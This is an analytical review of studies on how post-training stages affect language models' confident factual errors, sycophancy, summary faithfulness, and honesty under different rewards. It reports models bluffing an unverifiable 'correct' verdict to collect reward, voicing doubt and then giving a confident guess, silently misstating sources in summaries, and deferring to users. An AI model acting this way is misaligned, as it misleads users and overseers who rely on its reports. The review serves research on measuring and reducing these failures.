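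| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Confident errors, before → after | Increase | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 14.1× | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 35.4× | 3% → 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 15.7× | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 10.0× | 3% → 11% |
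| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 19.8× | 4% → 23% |

Most of the confident errors were real mistakes, such as naming Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars*. Two annotators checked 500 of them and confirmed 493.

Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points, but this explains little of the increase, since errors of all kinds grew by only 14% to 24%. A general rise in confidence explains more, because the post-trained models gave two to four times as many confident answers, including many more correct ones. If training raised every probability by the same rule, answers that previously had a probability of 80% would pass the threshold, and these are wrong more often than the answers already above it. The model would then look far more overconfident, even if it were no worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

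The size of the increase is uncertain because the paper's figures disagree. For Mistral-7B, accuracy falls in the pooled results, as in the table, but in the separate results it rises from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. A pooled score of 52.3% can't come from parts of 28.5% and 45.1%, so the figures must describe different runs or contain a mistake. The base Llama-3.1-8B makes 23, 38 or 63 confident errors, depending on the set of results. For Qwen3-8B, the increase is 35-fold in one place and tenfold in another. Confident errors rise about tenfold or more in every version, so the increase itself seems real, but its exact size depends on a few dozen answers from the base models.

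### Removing the chat format

Assistants normally receive questions in a chat format that marks the user's turn and the reply, and this format might itself make their answers more confident. To check, Huang and colleagues asked three post-trained models the same questions without the chat format.

| Model | Base model | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, no chat format | Share of the increase that remained |
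|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

Without the chat format, the post-trained models still made 13.7, 6.0 and 4.1 times as many confident errors as their base models. (The paper's introduction gives the range as 4.1 to 6.0, which leaves out Mistral.) Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the parameters account for most of the increase. Their counts barely support this for Mistral and don't support it for the other two models, where most of the extra errors disappeared without the chat format. Training may still have caused those errors by teaching the models to answer confidently inside a chat, but that would be a narrower effect than a general change in confidence.

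The remaining increase could also come from a difference in the prompts. The base models' prompt began with an instruction to answer concisely and two solved examples, one about the author of *1984* and one about the capital of France. The stripped prompt had only the question and a cue for the answer, although the paper describes the two prompts as identical. Examples can change how a model words its answer and how much probability it assigns to the first word. A fair test would use both prompts with both models.

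### From SFT to reinforcement learning

To see which stage raised confidence, Huang and colleagues tested Tülu 3 8B, an open series of models that starts from the base Llama-3.1-8B. Confident errors rose at every stage, from 63 in the base model to 258 after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after RLVR. Answers stayed about three tokens long, so length can't explain the increase. The rise after RLVR is a little surprising, because its reward comes from a program that checks answers.

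In a lineage based on Mistral-7B, the number of errors made with at least 95% confidence fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 at the next stage. The drop came from the way confidence was measured. The SFT model answered in full sentences of around ten tokens, and a sentence has many places where another word would have done as well, which lowers its average probability. With a threshold of 80%, confident errors rose from 1,341 to 1,473 after SFT. Whether SFT made this model more or less overconfident therefore depends on the threshold.

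Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the DPO objective. Let Δ be how much more the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than it did before DPO, measured in log-probabilities. The loss and its slope are

L = −ln σ(βΔ), ∂L/∂Δ = −β σ(−βΔ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a fixed setting. The slope is negative for every finite Δ, so training always gains something by separating the two answers further. The gain shrinks quickly, though. When βΔ reaches 4, the slope is about 4% of its starting value.

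The formula explains confident factual errors less well. Δ concerns the answers in the training pairs, and it can grow because the rejected answer becomes less likely, without the model becoming more confident about the director of an unrelated film. The formula also can't explain the increases during SFT and RLVR, which use other objectives.

The proposed remedy replaces βΔ in the loss with min(βΔ, M), where the ceiling is

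M = M₀ exp(−γH / ln|V|).

H measures how uncertain the earlier model was about the first token, and |V| is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. With the paper's main settings (M₀ = 3.8, γ = 1), the ceiling is 3.8 if the earlier model was certain and 1.4 if it gave every token equal probability. Once a pair reaches its ceiling, the slope becomes zero, so training stops pushing the two answers apart.

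The researchers trained Mistral's released assistant with the bounded and standard objectives, using ten passes through the same 3,000 preference pairs for each. After one pass, the bounded version made 2.4% fewer confident errors than the standard version (1,591 against 1,630). The gap peaked at 35.3% after eight passes (1,559 against 2,409) and was 30.7% after ten. By then, accuracy had fallen to 42.9% under the standard objective but was still 47.6% under the bounded one.

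This is the paper's best causal evidence, because the two runs share their data, format and starting point and differ only in the loss. It supports the fairly narrow claim that an unbounded objective produces confident errors when training repeats the same pairs many times. The assistant already had 1,615 confident errors before the experiment began, and one standard pass of DPO added only 15, so the experiment does not explain most of the assistant's confident errors.

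### Confident wording or confident belief?

A token's probability measures how likely the model is to write it, which depends on format and phrasing as well as on what the model treats as true. Averaging token probabilities can also make an answer look more likely than it is. If a model gives a name's first token a 90% probability and each of the next two 99%, the geometric mean is 96%, so the answer counts as confident even though the model had only an 88% chance of writing the full name.

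Huang and colleagues also converted the models' activations into a ranking of possible next words. For confident errors on PopQA, the correct answer's first token had a median rank of 42 in Mistral and 16 in Qwen. On TriviaQA, where the subjects are better known, the median ranks were 6 and 5. The errors on PopQA's more obscure questions look like ignorance, since the correct answer was usually well below the top of the ranking.

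In one of Mistral's later layers, a linear probe distinguished confident right answers from confident wrong ones with a score of 0.781 before post-training and 0.786 after ten passes of standard DPO (chance is 0.5). So the information that some answers were unreliable seems to have survived, even though the output probabilities no longer reflected it. But the researchers fitted a new probe to each model, so the probe may have found information that the model never uses, such as how famous the subject is.

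Most plausibly, these models didn't know the answers, and post-training made their guesses look certain. To learn more, researchers would need to compare the base and post-trained models' answers to each question. If the base model gave the same wrong name with 50% probability, training strengthened an existing guess. If it gave the right name, training replaced knowledge with an error, which would be much stronger evidence of an induced belief.

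### Firmness and deference

Researchers have used the same method to study where sycophancy comes from. Many attribute it to preference training because people tend to reward agreement. Several groups tested that explanation in October and November 2026, and their conclusions appear to conflict.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages on multiple-choice questions, adding a line such as "I think the answer is B". They separated two quantities that earlier studies had mixed. The lead is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested answer, measured before the suggestion is added. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

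Suppose a base model's answer leads the suggested answer by 1, and the suggestion reduces that lead by 1.5, so the model switches. If a post-trained model's answer leads by 4 and the same suggestion reduces the lead by 3, the model keeps its answer, even though the suggestion moved it twice as far. Counting changed answers would make the post-trained model look less sycophantic.

Yao and colleagues found that post-training multiplied the typical lead by roughly two to twenty, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, changed by only a few points. *The Alignment Paradox* found a similar rise in firmness using a different measure and different questions.

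The base models already deferred to claims in the prompt. They gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong, and more to insistence than to a hedged guess. Across ten comparisons of this kind, the effect had the same direction in the released model as in its base model in 196 of 200 cases. A line that mentioned an option without endorsing it produced between half and all of the professor's effect, so much of this deference isn't trust in the source.

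The results were different in conversation. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models abandoned more than half of the answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. In the Tülu 3 lineage, this tendency was strongest after SFT, and DPO reduced it. In Olmo 2, it grew at every post-training stage.

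### Which answers a model gives up

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) studied 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them saved during pretraining. In one of their 240 moral accounts, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and then had the user disagree. They measured how often the model changed its verdict after the disagreement and subtracted how often it did so after a neutral remark, because some models changed their verdict nearly half the time even after a neutral remark.

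In most lineages, models deferred to users before post-training began. In Olmo 3 7B, the extra rate of changed verdicts rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction data enters the mix. K2-Horizon, another open lineage, already deferred to users at its earliest released checkpoint. In Apertus, a Swiss lineage, the rate rose from 10 to 27 points after SFT. The median change from base model to finished model was 11 points, with increases in some lineages and decreases in others.

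Differences between the tests could explain why this result appears to contradict that of Yao and colleagues, whose base models mostly kept their answers. Yao and colleagues challenged correct answers that the model had chosen itself, while Huang and Cai challenged verdicts they had written for it, which a model may be more likely to abandon. Huang and Cai also had the user name the opposite verdict. When Yao and colleagues had the user name an alternative, the base Llama-3.1 switched on about half of the questions.

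Averages also revealed little about individual answers. Huang and Cai tried to predict which answers a finished model would change under pressure, after allowing for those it changes without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, using the model's own checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using a model that other developers had trained from the same base removed 19%. Across 29 lineages, using the base model typically removed about 3%.

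A base model and its finished assistant can be equally sycophantic on average but defer to the user on different questions. The average can stay the same even when the assistant makes a new error, so someone investigating one false answer needs to compare the checkpoints on that question.

### Does SFT or preference training do more?

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that sycophancy depends more on SFT and pretraining than on preference training. They ran three sycophancy tests on the checkpoints of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. The tests measure whether a model drops a correct answer when the user objects, whether it agrees with a user's stated opinion, and how far it protects a user's self-image when giving advice.

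Between the base model and the SFT checkpoint, agreement with opinions rose by 8 to 20 points and social sycophancy by 27 to 35. SmolLM3 had the 20-point rise, most of which came during midtraining, before SFT began. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The models' scores after SFT were at least 92% of their scores after preference training.

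The 92% figure overstates the role of SFT because it includes the base model's contribution. On the opinion test, Tülu 3 scored 72.1% as a base model, 84.8% after SFT and 92.0% after DPO. The SFT score is 92% of the DPO score, but SFT accounts for only 64% of the rise from the base score, and DPO accounts for the rest. In Olmo 3, more than half of the total rise on this test came during RLVR.

When users objected to correct answers, SFT models dropped those answers less often than their base models did in all three families. But the result for SmolLM3 depends on which checkpoint we treat as "before". Its base model dropped correct answers 65.9% of the time, its midtraining checkpoint 24.5% and its SFT checkpoint 53.4%. SFT therefore appears to reduce sycophancy by 12.5 points compared with the base model, but to increase it by 28.9 points compared with the midtraining checkpoint, which came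 immediately before SFT.

Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly the training texts activated a "sycophancy direction" inside each model. SFT and preference data scored similarly per example overall, but SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples. The researchers don't treat this as proof of cause. Within the preference data, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, so the preference objective did favour sycophancy somewhat. Stronger models that had already gone through preference training also wrote a sizeable share of the SFT data, so a model that imitated their answers could pick up the effects of a reward it never received.

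A study of summaries points more towards DPO. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for their central claim, which a model would accept in one version and reject in the other. They asked models to summarise each document and measured how much less often the summary was faithful when the model disagreed with the claim. A summary with a disclaimer still counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged.

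In the researchers' own training run, this gap was 9.7 points after SFT, and DPO added 12.1 points. In a second run without safety-related training data, the figures were 8.7 and 11.5. The SFT figures include any gap the base model already had. In the released Tülu 3 70B, DPO also changed the kind of error. On safety-related documents, the share of summaries that stated the opposite of the source without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

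The study shows that a training stage can increase false reports while the model's knowledge stays intact. The inaccurate summaries aren't evidence of false beliefs about the world, since a model that rewrites a document because it rejects a health myth may be right about the myth even though it misstates the document's contents.

### One lineage, five trends

Several of the studies tested the same Tülu 3 8B checkpoints, which allows a more direct comparison:

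| What the researchers measured | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident factual errors (Huang and colleagues) | 63 | 258 | 621 | 852 |
| Dropping a correct answer under objection (Yang and colleagues) | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agreeing with a user's opinion (Yang and colleagues) | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Protecting a user's self-image (Yang and colleagues) | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |
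| Gap in faithful summaries (Zahraei and colleagues) | – | 6.3 points | 26.1 points | 23.2 points |

These rows cover the same models, so differences between lineages can't explain why they disagree. DPO roughly quadrupled the gap in faithful summaries, made the models drop correct answers less often, and barely affected social sycophancy. The studies disagree mostly because they measure different behaviours, several of which go by the same name.

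Prompts affect the results even when studies describe the behaviour they measure in the same way. Yang and colleagues used open-ended mathematical and medical questions, with objections that escalated to invented citations, and found that the base model dropped correct answers more often than the models trained from it. Yao and colleagues found the reverse using multiple-choice questions and a single objection without reasons, comparing answers that the models had held with similar firmness.

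Some of the variation still comes from differences between model lineages. RLVR raised agreement with opinions by 11.7 points in Olmo 3 and by 1.5 in Tülu 3. The claim that "preference training causes sycophancy" is therefore too general to test, but researchers can test a claim about one behaviour, one recipe and one pair of checkpoints, and they often get a clear answer.

### When behaviour and internal state change at different times

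In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) tracked a small bias in both a model's answers and its activations. They asked models to judge fact-checked political claims, each shown with a profile of the person who had posted it. In the most closely matched tests, only the person's job changed, for example from line cook to accountant, so any difference in the verdict came from information irrelevant to the claim.

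The base version of Olmo 2 32B was slightly lenient towards people in lower-status jobs, but after SFT it was slightly suspicious of them. The bias went from −0.009 to +0.010, on a scale where 0.01 is about 0.4 percentage points for a model near 50%. It was +0.014 in the finished model, but AlDahoul and Zaki treat the increase after SFT as no real change.

To measure the internal effect, they found the direction in the model's activations that separated lower-status from higher-status jobs, added it to the activations and recorded how the verdict moved. This moved the base model's verdicts towards "true" by 0.009. It moved verdicts towards "false" by 0.005 after SFT, 0.009 after DPO and 0.011 in the finished model. The internal effect reversed at the same stage as the behaviour, then roughly doubled after the visible bias had mostly settled.

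SFT accounted for nearly all of the change in the model's answers, so studying answers alone would have missed DPO's substantial share of the change in activations. The job was equally easy to read from the activations at every stage, so training changed how the model used that information without removing it. Laubrock found much the same when he compared base and post-trained models.

The result is precise but narrow. The bias is less than one percentage point, and only two of the models with usable results showed it, both trained with versions of the Tülu 3 recipe. Meta's post-training of the base model behind Tülu 3 70B didn't produce it, and none of seven commercial models had it.

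### What a stage comparison can't separate

Small changes between checkpoints need a standard of comparison. AlDahoul and Zaki included irrelevant details, such as a favourite-colour emoji, and found that training shifted the models' response to the emoji by as much as 0.029, more than most of the job effects. They counted a job effect only if it exceeded such drift. In an earlier version of their analysis, they had also scaled up the base model's bias to allow for the finished model's better judgment. This produced an apparent effect of 0.069 in a smaller model, although the raw change was only 0.011, and the effect disappeared on new claims.

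The base model is usually the weakest part of the comparison because it has had little training in answering like an assistant. Yao and colleagues had to leave out the base Olmo 2 when they tested models in conversation, because it stopped replying with a letter. Yang and colleagues filtered out incoherent answers, which were common only in base models. Five of the 11 models and sizes that AlDahoul and Zaki tried failed basic checks, such as telling true claims from false ones.

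A base model's failures in conversation can bias the result in either direction. If it ignores an objection because it can't follow the conversation, it will appear to resist pressure. If researchers drop its incoherent answers, they compare a selected part of its output with everything the later checkpoint wrote. Using the assistant's chat format for both models makes the prompts the same, but only the later checkpoint was trained to use that format.

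The larger problem is that comparing checkpoints can attribute a change only to a stage as a whole, not to its data, format or objective separately. AlDahoul and Zaki knew that the bias had reversed during SFT, and they had all 866,138 training conversations, but they couldn't find a source that explained the reversal. Their search found almost no examples of claims attributed to people with named jobs. Methods that estimate a stage's effect without retraining have the same limit if they treat the stage as a single unit.

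Separating the effects of different parts of the training data takes further training runs. When Zahraei and colleagues removed the safety data, the gap in faithful summaries on safety-related documents shrank by 7.5 points after DPO, but summaries of documents with ordinary factual errors became slightly less faithful. Because these effects partly offset each other, the total gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, which understates how much the safety data mattered.

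They also repeated the DPO stage with relabelled pairs, so that the preferred answer was the faithful summary of a claim the model rejected. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points, close to the 9.7 points measured after SFT alone in their main run. The relabelling may therefore have removed nearly all of the gap that DPO had added. If so, the cause was what the pairs rewarded, not DPO as a method. Comparing the original checkpoints couldn't have shown this, because the method and the labels always changed together. Experiments that vary only the reward are designed to separate their effects.

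## Changing the reward and keeping everything else fixed

The most direct test of cause is an objective ablation, which changes only the reward between two training runs. Both runs use the same starting model, prompts and algorithm, so any difference between the finished models comes from the reward or from chance.

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it writes itself, so two models given different rewards also train on different text once they start to differ. That difference results from the reward, so it counts as part of the reward's effect. The two models still need the same prompts and answer format, which was not the case in one of the experiments below.

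Most of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It samples several of the model's answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and makes the above-average answers more likely.

### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues derived a minimum error rate for base models and also explain why errors survive post-training. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing gives the better average score however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that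 contains an invented fact.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model whose answer is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9 points, and a threshold of 75% needs a penalty of 3 (the paper says 2, which doesn't fit its own formula).

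This argument about incentives isn't backed by a training experiment. It also doesn't predict false beliefs. A student can guess on an exam without believing the answer, and a model can likewise learn to state a guess with more confidence than it has.

### Giving credit for "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the incentive by training two small assistants on factual questions with two rewards. The two-valued reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The three-valued reward differed only in giving 0 for "I don't know".

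When a GRPO group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the two-valued reward scores them all equally, so the model learns nothing from the group. The three-valued reward makes the abstentions more likely. In groups that also contained a right answer, abstentions became rarer during training even under the three-valued reward, so the model wasn't simply learning to refuse.

The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on CRAG, the question set used for training. In half of the tests, the model could consult retrieved documents.

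| Model and setting | Before training | Two-valued reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, documents | 48.8 / 43.5 / 7.7 | 60.3 / 39.5 / 0.2 | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no documents | 40.1 / 44.5 / 15.4 | 42.8 / 57.2 / 0.0 | 38.7 / 16.3 / 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, documents | 49.0 / 38.4 / 12.6 | 53.7 / 45.3 / 1.0 | 50.4 / 17.3 / 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 30.6 / 48.1 / 21.3 | 35.3 / 64.5 / 0.2 | 24.9 / 8.7 / 66.4 |

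The effect of the reward alone is the difference between the last two columns, which is 20 points in the first row and 56 in the last. The paper's headline result, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, compares a trained model with an untrained one. The two-valued reward left three of the four models with more wrong answers than they had before training. In the last row, abstentions fell from 21% of responses to nearly zero, while right answers rose by about 5 points and wrong answers by about 16.

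Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while training the Llama model with documents. As the reward rose from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5, wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%, and abstentions rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%. This steady response is good evidence that the reward was responsible. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 also reduced right answers from 56.6% to 50.5%.

These results cover only what the models say, so they don't establish what the models believe. On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time and the model trained with the two-valued reward was wrong nearly every time, but both may have been equally unsure of the answers.

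According to Bottman and Oblomkov, *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse unanswerable maths problems, and that adding such problems to the training set, with a reward for refusing them, restored the refusals. This changed both the data and the reward, so the result can't show how much each contributed.

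### When abstaining pays too well

A reward that favours abstaining can also produce false statements, because a model may say "I don't know" when it does know. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths with a penalty for wrong answers. The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so answering breaks even at a penalty of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 points.

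At a quarter of that penalty, the model answered almost everything. At four times the penalty, a well-informed model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, which should still include many easy problems. But in both runs at this higher penalty, the model ended up abstaining on at least 99% of problems, including every problem that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. Training did not lead the model to answer those problems, even though the scoring rule would have rewarded it for doing so.

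*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of collapse on other tasks and explains why it tends to be permanent. Once a model nearly always abstains, its sampled answers contain almost no attempts to compare with the abstentions, so training does little to push it back towards attempting the task. In a maze task where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, a small network stopped taking a safe exit when the exit earned 0.1, and took it every time at every tested reward from 0.3 upwards.

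Their alternative maximises

(1 − c) ln P(success) + c ln(1 − P(error)),

where c sets how strongly the model should avoid errors. The logarithm keeps up the pressure to succeed even when success has become rare. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, the most cautious setting reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and cost 3.1 percentage points of success, compared with a reward for success alone. This changes the training objective as well as the reward, so it is weaker evidence about the reward. The paper's examples of reasoning are still suggestive. A model trained for success alone wrote that it wasn't sure, then guessed and gave the guess as its answer. A reader who saw only the final answer would have no sign of the doubt.

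### Paying for accurate confidence

A reward can also depend on the confidence a model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, started from one 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model and trained it with an ordinary reward, a, equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They trained a second copy to state a confidence q between 0 and 1 as well, with the reward

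a − (q − a)².

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²,

which is highest when q equals p. At that point it equals p², so the model also gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right. Take the coding assistant whose fixes work 60% of the time. It expects 0.36 if it reports 60% and about 0.24 if it reports 95%. The ordinary reward would give it 0.6 in both cases.

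The form of the penalty matters. If the penalty used the logarithmic score, another standard measure of calibration, a model that gave an answer with a 50% chance of being right and reported 50% confidence would have an expected reward of about −0.19. If it gave an answer that was certain to be wrong and reported 0% confidence, it would get 0, so it would do better by answering wrongly on purpose. Damani and colleagues prove that the squared penalty doesn't create this incentive.

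They trained both copies on HotpotQA, a set of questions with paragraphs of evidence, after removing key paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions. The calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, measured over groups of answers with similar confidence.

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error, six other sets |
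|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

According to the abstract, ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but on HotpotQA the calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. Higher accuracy may explain the drop. The base model's calibration errors are about what it would get by always reporting 93% confidence, and the trained model's are about what it would get by always reporting 100%. If the models did roughly that, training raised stated confidence by about seven points everywhere. Accuracy rose by 23 points on HotpotQA, which more than offset the added confidence, but it hardly changed on the other datasets.

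The ordinary reward didn't depend on stated confidence, and the model stated its confidence only after training, when the researchers asked for it. The rise therefore looks like a side effect of learning to answer. A developer who checks only the rewarded behavior could easily miss it.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the copy trained with the calibration reward also had a different prompt and practised analysing its uncertainty before giving a confidence figure. Damani and colleagues partly addressed this by switching the analysis on and off at test time. Adding it to the ordinary model reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, and removing it from the calibration-trained model raised the error only from 0.03 to 0.09. The reward therefore probably explains most of the difference. A cleaner control would train a model to write the same analysis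 and confidence figure without rewarding the figure's accuracy.

It is less clear whether the ordinary model believed its own confidence figures. Its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than chance (a score of 0.50). The average probability it gave to the words of its answer did better, scoring 0.72 on HotpotQA and 0.60 elsewhere, so the model still had some information about which answers were doubtful. But a linear probe on the final layer scored only 0.55, and the word probabilities were almost as inflated as the stated confidence, with a calibration error of 0.36.

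### A claim that nobody checks

*Honesty Is a Race*, from November 2026, is the clearest experiment on honesty. A model judges programs and gets a reward of b for the verdict "correct", which can't be checked, or r for the verdict "buggy" with a working counterexample, an input on which the program fails. If the counterexample doesn't work, the model gets no reward. When a program is buggy, a model that bluffs by answering "correct" always gets b, while one that makes an honest attempt gets r with probability p, its success rate at finding counterexamples.

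Suppose GRPO samples n answers for a buggy program, of which k are bluffs and the rest are honest attempts. The expected average reward is (kb + (n − k)pr)/n. Subtracting it from the expected reward for each kind of answer gives

bluff: ((n − k)/n) × (b − pr)

attempt: (k/n) × (pr − b).

In any group that contains both kinds of answer, training therefore favours the bluff if b is greater than pr, and the honest attempt if pr is greater than b. On this simple account, honesty survives when

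pr/b > 1.

Most of the runs use logic puzzles as a stand-in for code. Each puzzle lists facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. If the model says the goal follows but gives no valid proof, it earns b. If it says the goal doesn't follow, it earns r, provided it also lists everything that does follow and a program accepts the list. The researchers could have checked both verdicts but deliberately left one unchecked. They define honesty as the share of puzzles whose goal doesn't follow where the model says so.

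In one comparison, the reward for a bluff, b, was 0.6 and r was 0.831, so r/b was about 1.4. For a model with p = 0.66, an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.55, less than the bluff (pr/b = 0.92). For a model with p = 0.77, it earns 0.64, more than the bluff (pr/b = 1.07). In three runs, the weaker model fell to between 4% and 15% honest by step 40 and ended at 20% to 47%. The stronger model ended its three runs at 78% to 82% honest.

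The stronger model was the weaker one after extra training that rewarded only verified answers. That training may have helped in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of p. But a separate model with p = 0.77, trained on easier puzzles with the same rewards, ended at 94% and 96% in two runs. The same reward can make one model bluff and leave a more capable one honest, so it makes little sense to call a reward dishonest without saying which model it trains.

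The researchers tested the threshold in seven settings, including two code models and the maths task above. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as honesty of 20% or less. The simple threshold doesn't explain why some runs slightly below 1 also avoided collapse, or why honesty fell sharply before recovering in some runs above 1.

### The pull from true claims

The unchecked verdict is sometimes right. Half the programs really are correct, and training on them makes the model say "correct" more often. Because the model uses the same words for both kinds of program, this also makes it more likely to bluff on buggy ones. The researchers add a term, κ, for this pull. To a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest when

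p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o c)/(W_t b).

Here p̃ is the success rate averaged over the items on which the model still gives both verdicts. W_t measures how many of the items where the unchecked claim is false are still undecided, and W_o does the same for the items where it is true. Each item adds h(1 − h), where h is the probability of the verdict "buggy" or "underivable", so an item with h = 0.5 adds 0.25 and an item with h near 0 or 1 adds almost nothing. The payoff gap c is how much more reward the right verdict earns than the wrong one where the claim is true. The coupling s measures how strongly an update on items where the claim is true changes the verdict on items where it is false, compared with an update on the false-claim items themselves.

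For the easier puzzles, s was 1.03, W_o/W_t was 1.57, c was about 1 and b was 0.6. These values give a κ of about 2.7, so a run would need a ratio of about 3.7 to become more honest from the first step. But κ mostly affects how a run starts, because models settle the true claims quickly, and pr/b affects where the run ends. In five runs above the simple threshold, κ fell far enough for the balance to turn within 11 to 18 steps, and honesty began to recover by steps 29 to 34.

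The dip is much deeper on code. At pr/b = 1.25, a 3-billion-parameter coding model fell from 66% honest to zero by step 30 and recovered only to 39% by step 100. The researchers then removed the correct programs from training, which sets κ to zero. Honesty at step 10 was 92%, compared with 26% in the ordinary run. But by step 30 this model called every correct program buggy, because nothing in its training still favoured the verdict "correct". This was a single run, but the effect was very large.

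### A control that pays at random

To find out why some runs below the threshold survived, the researchers built a control they call the lottery. It gives the honest verdict a reward of r at random, with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate, whether or not the supporting evidence is valid. Bluffs still receive b. At the start, the lottery and the real checker give the same average reward for the same verdicts, but only the real checker gives a model more reward as it gets better at producing valid evidence.

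The table gives one honesty figure for each run, taken at the end. The runs at 0.92 and 0.95 lasted 160 steps, and the others lasted 100.

| pr/b | Real checker | Random pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% |
| 0.92 (harder puzzles) | 20%, 47%, 36% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 0.93 | 76%, 35% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 85%, 68%, 78%, 83% | 0%, 1%, 0%, 0% |
| 1.07 | 94%, 96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the real checker recovered to between 68% and 85%, and all four with random reward collapsed. The real checker had raised the model's success rate from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio to about 1.06 before bluffs could replace the honest attempts. The "race" in the title is between the rising success rate and the spread of bluffs. The researchers compared the model's attempts with the starting model's on the same puzzles and found that about 11 points of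 a 12-point gain came from real improvement, rather than from the model attempting only puzzles it found easy.

The two groups of runs differed in whether the honest verdict had to come with valid evidence to earn its reward. Both used reinforcement learning with the same puzzles, answer format and initial reward sizes, so these shared features didn't cause the collapse. An ordinary before-and-after comparison would not have ruled them out.

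Chance still plays a large part near the threshold. The two checked runs at 0.93 matched in honesty and success rate through step 30 but ended 41 points apart. One of the four runs at 0.95 was 42% honest at step 140 and 83% at step 160, so its classification depended on when training stopped. The researchers predicted the odds better than individual outcomes. Before the runs at 0.92, they recorded a forecast that each checked run had a 4% to 13% chance of ending at least 60% honest and that all the random-pay runs would collapse. All three checked runs ended below 60%, and all the random-pay runs collapsed.

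### Paying too much for honesty

On code, a higher reward for honesty didn't always help, although the simple threshold suggests it should. Training a model to say "buggy" about buggy programs also makes it more likely to say so about correct ones, and above a certain ratio pr/b, this effect is stronger than the training on the correct programs themselves. From measurements made before training, the researchers estimated that ratio at about 2.2 for both code models.

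After training at a ratio of 2, the two models called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct, close to the 80% and 74% before training. At a ratio of 3, the figures were only 45% and 52%, so the models called about half of correct programs buggy. They also became better at recognising buggy programs, reaching 93% and 87%. On a test that used only buggy programs, they would have looked more honest than the models trained at a ratio of 2, which recognised 74% and 66%.

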